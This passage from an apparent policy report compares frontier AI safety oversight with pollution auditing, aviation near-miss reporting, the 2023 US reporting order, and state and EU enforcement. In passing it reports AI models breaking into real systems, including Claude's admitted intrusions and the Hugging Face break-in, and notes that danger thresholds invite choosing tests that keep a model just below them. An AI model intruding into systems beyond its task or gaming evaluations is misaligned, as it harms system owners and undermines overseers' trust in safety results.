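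By Toffel and Short's reasoning, Anthropic's admission that Claude had broken into real systems is better evidence about the company than its signature on the White House accord, because the admission exposed it to criticism and perhaps lawsuits. The weak result for plants with poor records is a bigger problem for AI than for air pollution. The air improves when most factories become cleaner, even if the worst do not. But an attacker can choose the AI model with the weakest safeguards, so a scheme that improves only careful companies may give the public little protection against deliberate misuse. It could still reduce accidents at those companies.

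### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this system. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated. The other plants kept the old system. Random selection makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American studies, in which companies chose whether to join or report.

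Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit. The plants then cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues changed several of the auditors' incentives at once, so the overall result does not show how much each change contributed.

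Frontier AI has only parts of that package. Companies choose their assessors, and although some assessors refuse payment, nobody has set up the common fund that Miles Brundage proposed. Government institutes and private assessors sometimes test the same model, but they usually ask different questions and rarely repeat each other's measurements. This overlap is therefore unlikely to expose an assessor who misses a fault or softens a finding.

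Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that received the audits. Plants presumably cut their emissions because an accurate report could now lead to penalties. An accurate report on an American AI model may embarrass its developer, but no federal law sets a level of risk above which the developer must act. Independent assessors might therefore make AI companies' reports more accurate without making their models much safer.

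### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learned from its mistakes through confidential reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

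The case for this system rests more on experience than on measurement. Pilots across the country could use it from the start, so researchers cannot compare them with similar pilots who lacked access. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of errors, because it rises when people become more willing to report.

The system depends on an organisation that collects reports but does not punish anyone, and it operates alongside compulsory rules. Airlines must report accidents, the FAA licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, and pilots can still be punished for violations they do not report. CAISI advises companies and, like NASA, does not regulate them. But frontier AI appears to have no equivalent service that takes reports of near misses from individual employees, removes the names and shares the lessons with every developer. The White House's clearinghouse does similar work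 for software flaws, but not for the behaviour of the AI models that find them.

Such a service might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when one team's observations never reached the leaders handling a later alert. It might also have warned other developers about the faulty internet settings in Irregular's tests. Neither use would have required publishing company secrets.

### How far the comparison goes

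| Feature | Where it existed | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common measure of harm | Toxic releases, reported by plant each year | Attack times and incident reports, with no common standard |
| A regulator that can act on bad results | Nuclear power, air pollution, Gujarat, aviation | The EU; more limited powers in California; no permanent federal safety regulator |
| Assessors the company does not choose | Gujarat's reformed audits | Government institutes, where companies give them access |
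| Repeat checks on assessors' work | Gujarat's reformed audits | Rare |
| Leniency for prompt, honest reports | EPA policy, aviation | Confidentiality in several schemes, but no general reduction in penalties |

King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants because American law made them report their emissions. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no measure of harm comparable to pounds of arsenic emitted. The worst harms that testers worry about have not happened, so a company's record of avoiding them is weak evidence of its safety, just as a chemical plant's record of avoiding a disaster would be.

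Air pollution regulators also know which substances are dangerous and how to reduce many of them, so a law can set a limit for a chemical and a company can install equipment to meet it. AI developers still have no reliable way to ensure that a very capable model will not pursue a task recklessly, and a law requiring them to prevent this would not give them one. Pollution studies are therefore a better guide to rules on honest testing and incident reporting than to rules that demand a safe model.

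The White House accord includes six companies, too few for the kind of statistical comparison that worked for 3,606 plants. But with so few, a regulator could examine each one closely, and the companies can watch one another. A serious accident at one would also damage the reputation of the rest, so they share an interest in preventing it.

That shared interest has limits. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting the industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think of pollution instead of reducing it. In their account, a voluntary code can be a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. The smoke screen works only while outsiders cannot measure the difference between companies, which is often the case in AI. Poor measurement makes the pollution results harder to apply to AI, but it also makes a scheme without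 outside checks easier to exploit.

### The 2023 reporting requirement

The United States briefly required AI companies to send their red-team results to the government. President Biden imposed the requirement in an executive order on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Companies developing models with more than 10²⁶ training operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their red-team results.

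The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to use this power. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The requirement had lasted less than 15 months.

Neither administration appears to have published an account of what the companies reported or what officials did about it, and it is unknown whether the order made any model safer. The order showed that the government could use an old law to demand such results quickly, and that one president could end the requirement in a day.

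Comparing companies' conduct before and after the order was revoked provides little evidence about the effect of legal pressure. Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models in 2025 with late or missing safety reports, but the order had required private reports to officials, not public ones, so its revocation does not easily explain those gaps. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic fixed faults that government testers had found, though no law required the tests.

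### Early enforcement in California, New York and Europe

Nobody could yet study an AI law the way King and Lenox studied the Responsible Care programme. California's law has been in force for eleven months. King and Lenox had six years of data from after the programme started, and they were still unsure whether it had slowed its members' progress.

The law has already changed what happens when a company breaks a promise. When companies fell short of their 2023 White House commitments, researchers could only give them a low score. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, the Midas Project could accuse the company of breaking the law, and OpenAI had to respond, whether or not a court would uphold the accusation.

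The same dispute shows how a transparency law might backfire. If companies can be penalised for breaking the promises in their safety frameworks, lawyers may advise them to promise less. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring frameworks to include some minimum content, so that a company gains nothing by being vague.

California's penalties are also small for the companies they cover. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. A company might therefore treat California's fine as a minor cost, though an investigation could do more damage through publicity and the release of internal documents. The state's investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion will be an early test of this.

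European compliance is harder for outsiders to judge, because the Model Reports are private and the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months. A company may have improved its testing to satisfy the AI Office without anyone else knowing, or it may have sent a poor report that officials are still questioning. New York's law is not yet in force.

Some legal pressure comes from outside these laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A court order to that effect would restrict the company far more than California's fines do. A judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, with few established standards to go by.

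### Blocked bills in Congress

Congress came under pressure to act in September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents and a public argument over whether to slow AI development. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act without a full vote, a method that fails if any senator objects. The Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act the same way. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, Belmore reports.

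These failures show that the bills lacked unanimous support, which contested laws rarely get, but not that a majority opposed them. Negotiations on a broader bill that would give companies a duty of care had also run into trouble. On the morning of Warner's attempt, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

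Company leaders signed the White House accord on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. The timing fits a common pattern in which an industry regulates itself partly to head off stricter rules. Toffel and Short cite research suggesting that self-regulation can work better than government regulation when the threat of regulation is high and the cost of acting is low. For AI companies, setting up an internal monitoring team is fairly cheap, but delaying a profitable model is expensive. The accord will therefore probably produce cheap measures more reliably than expensive ones.

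If the threat of legislation produced the accord, the companies may lose interest as the threat recedes. So far they have not abandoned it. In December, two months after the bill failed, they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards. But California, Florida and the EU were still putting pressure on them, so this doesn't show what they would do without pressure.

### The case against compulsion

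Opponents of compulsory testing expect companies to do only what the rule requires. Their best evidence comes from Gujarat, where compulsory audits produced false reports until the system for choosing and paying auditors changed. Auditors there often reported emissions just below the limit. Any fixed danger threshold for AI likewise gives companies a reason to choose the test, computing budget or scoring method that keeps a model just below it.

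Responsible Care shows that voluntary schemes can become box-ticking too, since its members could adopt more than 100 management practices without reducing pollution. Box-ticking seems to depend less on whether a scheme is compulsory than on whether anyone checks the results. If an AI law merely required every developer to "conduct red teaming", developers could easily comply by running a weak exercise. A law that let a regulator choose the assessor and repeat some of the tests would be harder to cheat, though it would cost more.

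The worry about candour has more support. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe companies that reported violations regulators might never have found and then received large fines. A company that investigates itself also creates records that prosecutors can demand and employees can leak. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that protected companies' environmental audits, offered immunity to companies that reported their own violations, or did both.

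Suppose an AI company suspects that one of its models has caused an incident that carries a $1 million fine. If the company does not investigate, officials have a 10% chance of finding out, so the expected fine is $100,000. If it searches its records thoroughly, the evidence it creates raises that chance to 50% and the expected fine to $500,000. The company therefore has a financial reason not to investigate. If the law cut the fine to $200,000 for incidents that the company uncovered itself, the expected fine after a search would be $100,000, the same as if it had not investigated.

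The example leaves out the benefit of fixing the fault, and many companies would investigate without the promise of leniency, as Anthropic did when it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. But the example shows that companies can be candid under legal pressure if the law treats those that find and report their own faults more leniently than those that hide them. The EPA tried to do this with its policy, and Pfaff and Sanchirico's results suggest that leniency must also cover serious faults if officials want to hear about them.

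Even a large discount on penalties may not persuade companies to report violations if they distrust the regulator. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a self-reported violation would make her less suspicious of a company, while another said it would make him more suspicious. Aviation avoids some of this uncertainty by having NASA receive the reports instead of the regulator, the FAA.

Opponents also argue that rules on AI would soon be out of date. The pollution studies provide little evidence on this, because the list of dangerous chemicals changed slowly. King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years, whereas OpenAI has already retired a hacking test that became too easy for its models. A law that named particular tests would become outdated, and California's computing threshold may too.

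Other duties would last longer because they would make sense whatever a model could do. Examples are requirements to report a break-in within a fixed time, to state how many days outside testers had with a model, and to let an assessor publish without the company's approval. The EU has partly separated the two kinds of rule by putting the basic duties in the AI Act and many of the details in a Code of Practice, which officials can revise without amending the Act.

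Voluntary promises are easier to update than laws, but a company can also drop one that has become expensive to keep. Several companies have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development.

Enforcement also needs people. In 1999, about half of American states told the EPA that they lacked the resources to carry out all the environmental inspections they had promised. An AI regulator with too few experts would have the same trouble, and companies could learn which of its demands they could safely ignore. Voluntary reports can help if they let officials spend less time on careful companies and more on the others. Toffel and Short found that environmental regulators did roughly this, inspecting plants less often after those plants reported themselves, but only if the plants already had clean records. In the later version of their study (2011), they concluded that these companies'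 improved conduct suggested the lighter treatment was warranted.
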